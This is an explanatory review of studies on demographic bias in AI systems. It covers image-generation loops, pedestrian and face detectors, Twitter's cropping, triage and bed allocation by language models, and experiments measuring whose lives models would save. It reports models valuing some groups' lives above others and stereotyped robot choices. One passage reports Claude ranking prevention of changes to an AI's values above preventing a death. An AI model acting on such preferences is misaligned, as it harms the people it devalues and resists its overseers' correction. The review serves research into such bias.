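Repeated exchanges could make a small skew much larger. In an invented example, a generator shows 60 men for every 40 women, and each pass through the loop doubles the ratio of men to women. The share of men rises to 75% after one pass, 86% after two and 92% after three. If each pass reproduced its input faithfully, the share would stay near 60%. The outcome depends on whether the models add a skew of their own when information is missing.

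In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested one pass of such a loop. They started with photographs of everyday scenes from the PHASE collection and of faces from RAF-DB. The vision-language model LLaVA described in up to 60 words what the person in each photograph was doing or feeling, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a new picture from the description. The descriptions rarely mentioned gender, age or ethnicity, so the image generator had to fill them in.

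| Starting photographs | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|
| Sports (PHASE) | 9% | 20% |
| Dance and music (PHASE) | 23% | 66% |
| Happiness (PHASE) | 50% | 77% |
| Happiness (RAF-DB) | 59% | 92% |
| Anger (PHASE) | 14% | 57% |
| Anger (RAF-DB) | 34% | 84% |

The paper's text gives 59% and 92% for happiness in both collections, but the counts for PHASE work out to 50% and 77%. The people pictured also became younger in nearly every category. In the dance and music pictures, the share of younger people rose from 33% to 86%.

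Dogan and colleagues say the increase in women among emotional faces fits a stereotype that women are more emotional. Other results make this less convincing. Women's share also rose among neutral faces, and it rose steeply among angry ones, even though Dominguez-Catena and colleagues had found that anger was linked with men in LAION's pictures. The change for sports also went against the stereotype. The generator may simply draw young women more often when a description focuses on a person's face or feelings and doesn't specify gender.

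The changes in ethnicity varied by emotion. Asian people's share of the happy faces fell from 16% to under 1%, while Black people's share rose from 8% to 20%. Among the surprised faces, White people's share rose from 86% to 98%. Changes in skin tone in the everyday scenes were mostly small and went in both directions.

Some of the measured drift could come from the labels. The original photographs had labels from the two datasets, while LLaVA labelled the generated pictures. If LLaVA tends to assign younger ages than human annotators do, part of the age change isn't real. But a labelling difference is unlikely to explain a rise from 34% to 84% women among angry faces.

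The loop also affected how well LLaVA recognised what people were doing. Its accuracy on sports pictures rose from 71% to 84% for men and from 67% to 76% for women, so the gap grew from 4 to 8 percentage points. For happiness, the gap shrank in one collection and grew in the other.

This experiment shows that a single pass can change who appears in a picture, often by a large amount, but not that the change keeps growing. Dogan and colleagues used only one pass in the main experiment because successive pictures and descriptions were very similar in preliminary runs with more passes. They also didn't train a new model on the generated pictures, so they didn't test the effect on future training data.

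## Systems that decide who is seen, kept in the picture or treated first

A system can disadvantage some people relative to others without anyone asking it to compare them. A detector may miss people who look unlike most of its training examples, and a cropping tool may cut someone out because another face scored slightly higher. A hospital program may rank patients by a number that only stands in for their need. Researchers have measured unequal results in all three cases. Image data probably contributed to some of these results, but those from hospitals come from spending records, triage notes or language models. None of the studies traces a result to film.

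### How a low average error can hide a small group

Training reduces a model's average error over all its examples, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose a developer has pictures of 950 adults and 50 children, and training could produce either of two pedestrian detectors.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Everyone missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95 (10%) | 5 (10%) | 100 (10.0%) |
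| Second | 76 (8%) | 20 (40%) | 96 (9.6%) |

Training favours the second detector, which misses fewer people overall but four times as many children. There are 19 adults for every child, so a one-point improvement for adults outweighs any loss of less than 19 points for children.

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) gives this as one reason a detector might perform poorly on a smaller group. Another is that a model usually performs better on new pictures of a group if it was trained on many examples of that group. Neither effect is inevitable, since a model with enough capacity can improve on the smaller and larger groups at once.

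### Finding faces and pedestrians

The most direct recent test, by Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) in *WIDER-FAIR*, changed the training data. They labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of people in a standard collection of photographs. They trained YOLOv5, a widely used detector, to find faces, then trained more versions that each left out one ethnic group. They trained each of these versions on the same number of pictures and tested them all on the same set, which was about equally difficult for every group.

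| Group left out of training | Asian faces found | Black faces found | Indian faces found | White faces found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.0% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Black | 91.1% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Indian | 90.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.4% |

The detector trained without Black faces found two to three points fewer Black faces than the other versions did. Its gap between White and Black faces was 6.5 points, compared with 3 or 4 in the others. Leaving out Asian or Indian faces did not make those faces harder to find.

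The training pictures therefore matter, but a group's scarcity in them can't explain the whole gap. White people made up 71% of the collection, and Black, Asian and Indian people roughly a tenth each. The detector still found Asian and Indian faces slightly more often than White ones, and it had trouble with Black faces even when it had trained on them. Moussi and colleagues suggest that some of the difference comes from the learning process. Differences of a point or less mean little, because the results are averages of only three training runs per version and one person assigned all the labels.

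They also left out one sex at a time. Leaving out women's faces cut the gap between the sexes from 3.0 points to 1.4, but only because the detector became worse at finding women. Its success rate for men hardly changed.

Research on pedestrians also suggests that the size of a group doesn't fully explain how often detectors miss its members. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European street pictures and compared the results by pose. The detectors tended to miss people with straight elbows more often than people with a bent one, although three-quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows. They also did worse with people seen from the side, who are often the ones crossing the road. The study did not compare demographic groups, but a gap between two groups could partly reflect how their members were standing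 or walking.

The largest demographic gap in detection is between adults and children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight research detectors on four sets of street images and calculated the share of each group the detectors missed.

| Comparison | Missed in the first group | Missed in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Adults and children | 23.8% | 43.9% |
| Men and women | 20.3% | 21.5% |
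| Lighter and darker skin | 30.2% | 29.7% |

Only the age gap was statistically significant on average, and it was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and collection. The few significant differences by skin tone ran against the usual expectation. Three general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned pedestrians more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points. Gender made almost no difference by day. At night, the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and the gap was significant for six of the eight detectors.

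The detectors missed children more often than adults, but this barely affected the overall miss rate because only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians labelled by age were children. The detectors missed about 24.3% of all these pedestrians, and would still have missed 23.8% if they had found children as reliably as adults. Even Cascade R-CNN, one of the two most accurate detectors, missed 27% of children, compared with 5% of adults.

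Those counts describe the test pictures, so they don't establish that the detectors had seen too few children in training. Li and colleagues offer another explanation, that children are small and detectors struggle with small objects. Children tended to take up little of the picture, as did the pedestrians the detectors missed. Comparing children with adults who appear equally small would help separate the two causes. If size is the main cause, adding more children to the training data might close only part of the gap.

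The result on skin tone differs from the earlier finding by Wilson and colleagues. They trained detectors on BDD100K, a set of US driving pictures in which they counted about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned pedestrians as darker-skinned ones. The detectors' average precision, a measure that also penalises false alarms, was 4 to 10 percentage points lower for darker-skinned people. Neither the time of day nor people being partly hidden explained the gap.

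Wilson and colleagues' main test included only 100 darker-skinned pedestrians, and they calculated that the score for that group could be off by 17 points. They had more confidence in the gap between lighter- and darker-skinned pedestrians because it also appeared in the larger training set and persisted across many training settings. Li and colleagues used Wilson and colleagues' skin-tone labels for that larger set, but tested different detectors and counted only missed people. Any of these changes could explain the different result. The evidence that today's detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often is therefore weaker than the evidence that they miss children.

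### Giving way to a pedestrian

A car also has to decide whether to stop for a pedestrian it has detected. Some experimental driving systems leave this decision to general-purpose AI models. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models with descriptions of 3,157 real street scenes in which someone was about to cross. They removed any mention of the person's gender, then added one characteristic at a time, such as gender, age, religion or a disability, and kept the rest of the scene the same.

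Qwen-3, a small model with 8 billion parameters, had the largest differences. It stopped 92% of the time when the description gave no gender and 61% when the pedestrian was a woman. It stopped only 10% of the time for a pedestrian described as paralysed. That description is odd for someone about to cross a road, so the model may have treated it as a sign that the person would not move. Llama 3.1 also stopped least often for paralysed pedestrians, but it still stopped 95% of the time, compared with at least 99.6% for every other disability label.

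GPT-4o, a much larger model, nearly always stopped, and most of the differences between groups of pedestrians weren't statistically significant. Some of the significant differences were as small as half a percentage point. For example, it stopped slightly less often for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones.

Yoldas and colleagues also tested models on photographs. Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7% of the pedestrians it had labelled "fair white" and for none it had labelled as dark-skinned. This is weaker evidence, because the scenes differed and the skin-tone labels came from the model itself. The model also stopped for too few people in any group to be usable as a driver.

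Yoldas and colleagues compare this pattern with human drivers in the United States, who leave Black pedestrians waiting about 32% longer at crossings. The researchers did not test what caused the models' differences, which could have come from text about driving, photographs or later training.

### Twitter's automatic crop

Twitter used to crop large photographs automatically for its previews. The software gave each point in a picture a saliency score, which predicts how strongly that point draws people's gaze, and placed the crop around the highest-scoring point. Its model had learned from three public datasets of where people look in pictures. In September 2020, users began posting examples in which the crop kept a lighter-skinned person and cut out a darker-skinned one.

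Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), who worked at Twitter, tested the company's system in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They used photographs of celebrities whom Wikidata, a public database, lists as Black or White and as female or male. For each pair of groups, they drew one random photograph from each group, joined the two side by side and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They repeated this 10,000 times per pair of groups. The people in the photographs also differed in pose, clothing and lighting, so the method relies on these differences averaging out.

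If the model treated two groups equally, each would win 50% of the time. White women won 63.5% of their comparisons with Black men, with a margin of error of about one point. Across all the groups, the model strongly favoured women over men and, less strongly, White people over Black people. Films and web pictures show more men than women, so one might have expected the model to favour men.

The racial preference depended on whether the model scored the two photographs together. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately and compared the top scores, the model favoured Black men over White men, and its preference for White women over Black women shrank. Its preference for women over men remained.

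Contrast could explain this. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. In a Twitter user's small experiment with plain white backgrounds, the model favoured Black faces. Yee and colleagues call this explanation speculative and say it wouldn't excuse the unequal results.

Always choosing the highest-scoring point also magnified small differences. Two faces in a photograph often score almost the same, but everyone who posts the photograph gets the same preview, so if it spreads widely, a very large audience may see only one of the two people. Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias" and suggest that software could instead choose at random among the high-scoring points or let the user decide.

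The model learned from pictures, so image data shaped its scores. But Yee and colleagues varied the test pictures, not the training data, so they couldn't tell whether the mix of people in the training pictures caused the model's preference. If contrast explains the preference, training on pictures of equal numbers of Black and White people might have produced the same one.

"Image Cropping on Twitter" recommended that the company stop using a model to crop photographs around the areas people were predicted to look at first, partly because people still wouldn't control how they appeared even if the crops kept each group in the picture equally often. In May 2021, Twitter's phone apps began showing most single photographs in full.

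### A robot that matches faces to words

In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), Hundt, Agnew and colleagues tested a simulated robot that used CLIP to decide which of several blocks, each with a photograph of a face on it, best matched an instruction. When instructed to choose the "criminal" block, the robot picked Black men's faces more often than White men's.

A face doesn't show whether someone has committed a crime, so the sensible response was to leave all the blocks alone. But a robot that picks the block with the highest similarity to the word will always pick one, even when none is a good match.

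Of the cases here, this one is the most closely connected to captioned images, because the robot chose among people using associations that CLIP had learned from such images. The connection cannot be fully traced, because CLIP's training data remains private.

Robots can also reproduce prejudice from language models. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested which facial expressions two older models would choose for a robot to show different people. GPT-3.5 chose sadness for people who were blind or had lost a limb. Mistral 7B chose disgust for Christians, Muslims and Jews, and fear for Arabs. Both models work only with text, so the prejudice probably did not come from pictures.

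### When cost stands in for need

A system can predict accurately and still rank people in the wrong order if it predicts the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The program gave each patient a risk score. Those above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

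The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the program predicted the cost of each patient's care. Cost and need differ because unequal access to care means that less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The averages for the study's 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients show the problem.

| Average per patient in a year | White patients | Black patients | Difference |
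|---|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 | +58% |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 | +12% |
| Percentile of risk score | 50 | 52 | +2 points |

The Black patients were much sicker but cost only slightly more to treat, so even a perfect forecast of cost would have understated their need. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

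The program behind this result used insurance claims, not films or photographs. Adding more Black patients to its training data would not have corrected it, because their recorded costs would still have been too low for how ill they were. The mistake was to use predicted spending as a measure of need, much as the invented coastguard program used a prediction that someone would be rescued as a reason to rescue them.

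### Language models in emergency triage

Emergency departments use triage to decide who needs care first, usually on a scale from 1 (immediate) to 5 (not urgent). A model trained on past triage records learns to predict the level a nurse would assign. That level is a stand-in for the patient's need, and the model can repeat any unequal treatment in the nurses' decisions.

In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues looked for bias in triage records from Bordeaux University Hospital in France. They adapted Mistral NeMo, a language model with 12 billion parameters, to the records. They then used a second model to swap the patient's sex in 72,444 test records without changing the medical details.

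The predicted level changed in 8.4% of the pairs. Most of these changes cancelled out, because some favoured the female version and others the male. Overall, the female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely to get a less urgent level. With records from a Boston hospital, the level changed in 28% of pairs and the net difference was 2.2 points.

These differences are statistically clear but small. In Bordeaux, the average shift was about a hundredth of one triage level, which Guerra-Adames and colleagues consider unlikely to matter for any individual patient. The method is also sensitive to inconsistencies in the records, which can move the predictions much more than the patient's sex does. When the researchers changed the sex in the written notes but not in the separate data field, predicted urgency tended to rise by 10 to 12 points on the same kind of net measure, whichever way they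 changed it.

The gap disappeared when the researchers retrained the model on records without sex markers, so it depended on explicit mentions of sex. They think it reflects stable patterns in the hospital's records. They caution that no one can tell from the records what nurses did at the bedside or which triage level would have been correct.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five general-purpose models without training them on triage records. They wrote short case descriptions from Boston emergency records and made 9,346 pairs that differed in the patient's gender and first name. The urgency level the model assigned changed within 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano, the lowest rate, and 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super, the highest.

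A high rate of change doesn't necessarily mean that one gender does worse. Young and Matthews also divided the number of changes that disadvantaged the woman by the number that disadvantaged the man. The third column below uses their ratio to show how 100 changed pairs would split between the two.

| Model | Ratio of women to men at a disadvantage | Out of 100 changed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.15 | 68 women, 32 men |
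| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.34 | 57 women, 43 men |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.92 | 48 women, 52 men |

The other two models, Mistral-Small-3.2 and GPT-4.1-Nano, were close to even. Nemotron changed its answer most often but treated men only slightly worse overall. Its answers were far less stable than those of Gemini, whose level changed in 11.7% of pairs. By a rough calculation, women came out about 1.8 points ahead of men with Nemotron and about 1.7 points behind with Gemini.

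The effects of first name and stated gender also differed between models. With DeepSeek, changing only the gender disadvantaged women, at a ratio of 1.57. With Gemini, the same change favoured neither gender overall, and the disadvantage to women appeared only when the name changed too. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain most of Gemini's changes, because its answers differed in only 0.4% of cases when the researchers repeated the same input, and in 0.5% of pairs when they removed name, age and gender.

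Young and Matthews's results show that these details affect triage decisions, but not how the models learned to use them. The cases were entirely in text. Medical writing, other web text and preference tuning could all have contributed, but there is no specific evidence that film or photographs did.

### Allocating hospital beds and treatment

Allocating beds and treatment slots makes the competition between patients more explicit, because giving a place to one can mean refusing another. In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, Arslan (2026) simulated a disaster in which GPT-4o-mini allocated a small number of hospital beds. The patients in each of 2,304 matched pairs differed in only one detail, such as nationality, religion, body type or brand of phone. Treatment was unequal in 6.9% of pairs when a single model made the whole decision, and in 6.1% when nine copies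 of the model divided the work of assessing patients, allocating beds and checking decisions. That difference could easily be due to chance.

These percentages count any unequal outcome, whichever patient benefited, so they don't show that a particular nationality or religion did worse. Arslan attributes every difference to the detail that changed, but the study includes no pairs of identical patients, which would have shown how often outcomes differ by chance.

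*Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Each model divided 100% between two patients to show how strongly it would prioritise each. In one version, treatment had an 85% chance of working for Person A and an 82.5% chance for Person B. Success would give either patient about 20 years of healthy life, so A's expected benefit was 0.5 years greater (20 × (0.85 − 0.825)). The researchers then added a sentence about the patients' circumstances and asked again.

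All four models moved toward Person B when B was someone's main caregiver, was a parent or had a lower income. They tended to move toward A when B was older. Telling them that A was male and B was female had no meaningful effect on any of them. The shifts toward poorer patients are evidence against the idea that models simply favour higher-status groups.

The way the researchers asked also affected the results. GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2.5 tended to shift more when they could see their first answer. Gibson and colleagues think the models may take the extra sentence as a hint that it should change the decision. More loaded wording, such as "disadvantaged background", often increased the shift. These reactions suggest that the conversation itself caused part of the effect, and the experiment doesn't connect the rest to any particular training data.

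The models moved less when the medical difference was larger. Shifts were smaller when A's expected advantage was 1.25 healthy years than when it was 0.5, and there was no meaningful shift when it was 5.

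## When language models are asked whose lives to save

Researchers can ask a language model whom it would save, changing only the groups that the people belong to. In the best-known experiment, the choices made by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. Later tests found that most models ranked White people below other racial groups and men below women. This is the opposite of what under-representation alone would predict, because films and web pictures show White people and men most often. Several experiments have found gaps in the same direction, but their size depends heavily on how researchers word the question.

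### From forced choices to an exchange rate

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one group that a model's choices treat as equal to one life in another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) calculated these rates from thousands of forced choices. Each prompt described two outcomes, for example one in which 600 Christians survive a terminal illness and one in which 500 Muslims do. The model had to choose the one it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers presented every pair in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times.

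They then gave each outcome a utility, a number that stands for how strongly the model favours it. The utilities are the ones that best reproduce the model's choices under the formula

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² measures how much that utility varies from one answer to the next. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference into a probability. Two outcomes with the same average utility each get a probability of 50%.

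For each group, the researchers fitted a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers of people:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b.

The term b is the utility of saving one person, and a sets how much the number of lives matters. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1 to 10. The exchange rate between two groups comes from the numbers of lives at which their utilities are equal.

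Suppose the curve for group A is 0.5 ln(N) + 1.0 and the curve for group B is 0.5 ln(N) + 0.2.

1. Saving 10 people from A has a utility of 0.5 × 2.30 + 1.0 = 2.15.
2. B's curve reaches 2.15 when ln(N) = (2.15 − 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = 3.90, which means about 50 people.
3. The model's choices treat 50 lives in B as equal to 10 in A, an exchange rate of 5.

When both curves have the same slope, the rate is exp((b for A − b for B) ÷ a), whatever the number of lives. If the slopes differ, the rate changes with the number of lives, so a single figure is only a summary.

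Large exchange rates are easy to misread because the formula divides by the slope, a. If the two variances in the choice formula add up to 1, the model in this example picks A 79% of the time when the numbers of people are equal. Halving the slope of both curves to 0.25 leaves that percentage unchanged but raises the exchange rate from 5 to about 25. A very high rate can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one group, or that the number of people saved has little effect on its choices.

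### Whose lives ranked higher

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choices treated ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. The choices also ranked lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below those in Pakistan. They treated roughly ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist's. GPT-4o may still answer that it has no preference between countries if asked directly.

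The most widely repeated figure is that GPT-4o valued a life in Nigeria about 20 times as much as a life in the United States. It comes from the blogger Arctotherium's account, in Pirate Wires, of the study's country chart. Mazeika and colleagues' text gives no number for Nigeria. A critic who reran the published code got about 12 for Nigeria instead of 20, and about 6 for Japan instead of 10. The order of the countries was the same, so the ranking seems easier to reproduce than the exact rates.

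Later in 2025, Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models. Most of them valued White lives far less than those of other racial groups.

| Model | White lives treated as equal to one Black life |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 | about 20 |
| Grok 4 Fast | about 1 |

GPT-5 treated the other racial groups almost equally, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave similar results. The gaps between men and women were much smaller than the racial gaps. In Claude Haiku 4.5's choices, a man's life was worth about two-thirds of a woman's, while in GPT-5 Mini's, one woman was worth 4.35 men. Grok 4 Fast treated the races and sexes almost equally. Arctotherium guesses that its developer, xAI, did this deliberately.

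The models didn't always favour the less powerful group. DeepSeek V3.1 valued native-born Americans more than four times as much as skilled immigrants, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked native-born Americans below every kind of immigrant except those the prompt called "illegal aliens".

The results for race and sex are hard to explain by how often groups appear in training data. If appearing more often made a model value a group's lives more, the models should have favoured White people and men. The data could still be responsible, because a group can appear often but be portrayed unfavourably.

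### A rescue robot with two kinds of answer

An older experiment, reported in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, found a similar reversal without asking models to choose between people. Researchers gave language models an unfinished statement in which a rescue robot assigns a person low, medium or high priority. They filled in a description such as "a blind person" or "a Nigerian person" and measured how probable the models made each priority level.

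GPT-3.5's average probability of giving someone a low priority was about 10%, but it was at least 70% for people described as White, atheist, "normal", able-bodied, nondisabled, or cisgender (having a gender that matches the sex recorded at birth). Most of these are socially dominant groups. Mistral 7B, a small open model, was less consistent. It gave a low priority to White, American and able-bodied people, but also to Indians, Kenyans and Buddhists, and to both women and men.

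The same models gave much less favourable answers on other tasks. In one, an office-cleaning robot had to predict the state of a room from a description of the person who used it. GPT-3.5 put the probability of "dirty" at 80% or more for a "Gypsy" person, children, teenagers and people with ADHD. Mistral 7B put it above 50% only for a Black person. GPT-3.5 also assigned low trust to "Gypsy", blind and paralysed people as partners in factory work, and Mistral 7B rated Palestinians and Muslims as high security risks.

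A model can therefore associate a group with something insulting and still give it a high rescue priority. The researchers plausibly suggest that the rescue answers reflect how vulnerable some groups are in disasters. Disabled people, for example, may face inaccessible shelters and exits. On this reading, a low priority for a nondisabled person reflects less need for help rather than less worth.

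The experiment used one wording for each task, so it can't show whether different wording would change the answers. It also measured the probability of a label, not a decision about two people in danger. A robot with enough time and equipment to save everyone might give someone a low priority and still rescue them.

### Where the tilt could come from

The words used for a group affect the result, so the models are not applying a fixed judgement about the people themselves. In Arctotherium's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other category of immigrant but put "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, although the two terms cover largely the same people. GPT-3.5 linked "Gypsy" people with dirty rooms but not "Romani" people. Both words refer to the same group, and many Romani people consider "Gypsy" a slur.

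Writers who use "undocumented" tend to be more sympathetic to the people they describe than those who use "illegal alien", and a model trained to predict text will learn the difference. Something similar could happen with "White", which may appear disproportionately in discussions of privilege or racism because writers often leave a White person's race unstated. People also seldom use "cisgender" outside discussions of gender. Such a portrayal skew, attached to the label, could lower a group's rank even if text that omits the label describes its members kindly.

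Fagan, Juyaal and colleagues (2025), in *The Biased Samaritan*, found some support for this. They wrote 103 everyday situations, each worded four ways, and asked ten models to rate from 1 to 100 how likely a person was to help somebody else. Some prompts mentioned only "a person", while others added a race, gender or age.

Adding "male" or "middle-aged" usually made little difference, and neither did adding "White" for six of the ten models. Fagan and colleagues conclude that these models treat a White, male adult as the default person. Yet most of the models rated other groups as more helpful than that default. Women scored 1.8 points higher on average than a person of unstated gender, and non-binary people 6.7 points higher, but most models gave teenagers lower scores.

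GPT-4o stood out on race, rating White people 3.3 points less likely to help than an unspecified person. It rated Black people 1.4 points less likely, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. These ratings are about kindness, not whose life to save, and scores for the same situation typically varied by 4 to 8 points between wordings. Still, the ratings suggest that the tilt extends beyond questions about death.

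Evidence from image captions is mixed on whether the tone of text about a group explains how language models value its members' lives. In the LAION-400M image dataset, captions for images of men were more often negative than those for images of women, which fits the lower value the models place on men's lives. But GPT-4o's choices put Muslim lives above those of Christians and atheists, even though captions for images of Middle Eastern people were the most often negative. Language models also learn from far more than captions, so a proper test would need to measure how their training text describes each group.

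Preference tuning could also produce the tilt. Fagan and colleagues suggest that companies may have responded to earlier findings of prejudice against minorities. Raters who penalise insults to some groups more than others could push a model in the same direction. Mazeika and colleagues think the original training data is a more likely cause, because larger models from different companies converge on similar utilities. But they tested chat models, which have all gone through later training, and companies may use similar rules and raters, so the convergence could come from either source. Comparing one model's exchange rates before and after tuning would be more informative.

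Tuning doesn't necessarily remove what a model learned earlier. Bai and colleagues reported in 2025 that models that appear unbiased when asked directly still form stereotyped associations. Psychologists similarly distinguish explicit bias, which people express openly, from implicit bias, which shows up indirectly. For a language model, these terms describe two kinds of test, neither of which necessarily reveals a single underlying attitude. In the life-saving results, the indirect measure often favours negatively stereotyped groups, which complicates the distinction further.

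Models may also treat a question about whose lives to save as a question about who needs help. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Kerche and colleagues in which GPT-4o-mini compared places on qualities ranging from measurable facts to matters of taste. It systematically favoured rich Western places, and GPT-4o's answers differed by less than 3%. If GPT-4o favoured poorer countries in general, it should have favoured them in these comparisons too. A model that ranks Nigeria low on matters of taste but high when choosing whose lives to save could be treating rescue as a form of aid. This would also fit the triage experiment in which models shifted toward patients with lower incomes.

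### Spelling out who dies

The critic who reran the GPT-4o experiment thought the original question was ambiguous because the model had to compare two pieces of good news without being told that choosing one group meant the other would die. The critic therefore added this consequence to each option. For example, in one option 600 Christians were saved and 500 Muslims died, and in the other 500 Muslims were saved and 600 Christians died.

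| Comparison | Original wording | With the deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| US lives per Nigerian life | 12 | 2.0 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but most of the gap disappeared. The critic wasn't sure the method was precise enough to distinguish a rate of 1.4 from equality.

News that someone was saved can also imply other things. The critic's example was a person saved from malaria. In Nigeria this is good news, because malaria is common there. In the United States it might also mean there has been an outbreak, so a reader could reasonably welcome it less without thinking an American life is worth less.

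Mazeika replied that the experiment concerned terminal illness, which occurs everywhere, so the malaria example doesn't apply. He also argued that the reworded options describe different states of the world, so one shouldn't expect their utilities to be identical. Both points are reasonable, but a real rescue decision is much closer to the reworded question. If an AI system can send a boat to only one of two groups, its choice also affects the other group.

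Mazeika added that the rates moved much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering. This matters because many current systems reason at length by default. Answers given without reasoning are still relevant, since a developer may turn reasoning off to save time or money.

### When equality is an available answer

A forced choice gives a model no way to indicate that two options are equally good. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option in 2025, GPT-4o consistently chose to value human lives equally. They argue that changing the allowed answers can make a model's preferences look very different.

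Mazeika and colleagues had already considered indifference, and found that models often express it by picking the same letter whichever order the options appear in. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money both times at $10,000 and the car both times at $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns a constant "A" into a 50–50 split, and across many models this made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices the researchers had held back.

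This is a good answer to the worry that the exchange rates only reflect a tendency to answer "A". A rate of ten is also hard to explain as tie-breaking. If GPT-4o valued the groups equally and only broke ties in favour of Japan, it would still choose two Americans over one Japanese person, and the rate would stay near 1.

But averaging can't show what the model would do if equality were one of the answers. A model might pick "neutral" because it has learned that this is the proper thing to say about human lives, and still favor one group when it has to choose. Which result matters depends on whether the system can decline to rank people, as a chatbot can but a program that has to fill one hospital bed sometimes can't.

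### The same choice in a news article or a vlog

Changes in spelling, layout or language don't seem to explain the results. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions from English into six other languages, altered the punctuation and placed the questions after long passages of computer code, but the order of GPT-4o's preferences changed little. None of these changes gave the model a different task, though.

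Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to choose between pairs of outcomes, using five versions of each question. Four versions framed the choice as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and the fifth, neutral version included no task. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words) before choosing. The 50 outcomes included averting one death, or adding one year of life, in each of seven regions of the world.

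The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, largely because any model will rank curing Alzheimer's disease above owing someone money. Rankings within the human-life category were less stable. Trhlik and colleagues found the two contexts whose rankings agreed least for each model, and the correlation for these pairs averaged 0.71. It was 0.42 for Qwen3-30B and 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked the regions in almost the same order whatever it was writing.

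Claude's rankings were less consistent across contexts when it compared lives with something else. When writing a school essay, for six of the seven regions it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there. It did this for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three contexts.

The ratios between utilities also shifted. For the typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio in any context was 2.47 times the smallest. Trhlik and colleagues call these ratios exchange rates. Unlike Mazeika and colleagues' numbers of lives, they are one outcome's utility divided by another's, so they can change greatly when the second utility is close to zero. A 2.47-fold shift therefore doesn't mean that a rate of ten American lives would become four or 25.

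The neutral version produced rankings that differed more from the rest than those of any other context except the Reddit post. This weakens the idea that a bare question reveals a model's preferences unaffected by context. When Trhlik and colleagues asked about qualities such as a country's "vibes", all five models also leaned more toward richer countries in the neutral version than on average.

### Swapping the man and the woman

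Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, used a paired test that doesn't require an exchange rate. They had a separate language model, DeepSeek LLM, draft dilemmas in Chinese about family, work, education and public life, and three graduate annotators checked the drafts. In each dilemma, two people propose different decisions, and the model being tested has to support one. The researchers then swapped the two people's genders and left everything else unchanged.

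Across seven models, the swap changed 8.1% of decisions on average, from 5.6% for Qwen3-Max to 9.9% for Llama3-8B. When a decision changed, the model had supported the woman's proposal both times or the man's both times. Depending on the model, 69% to 99% of these cases favored the woman's proposal.

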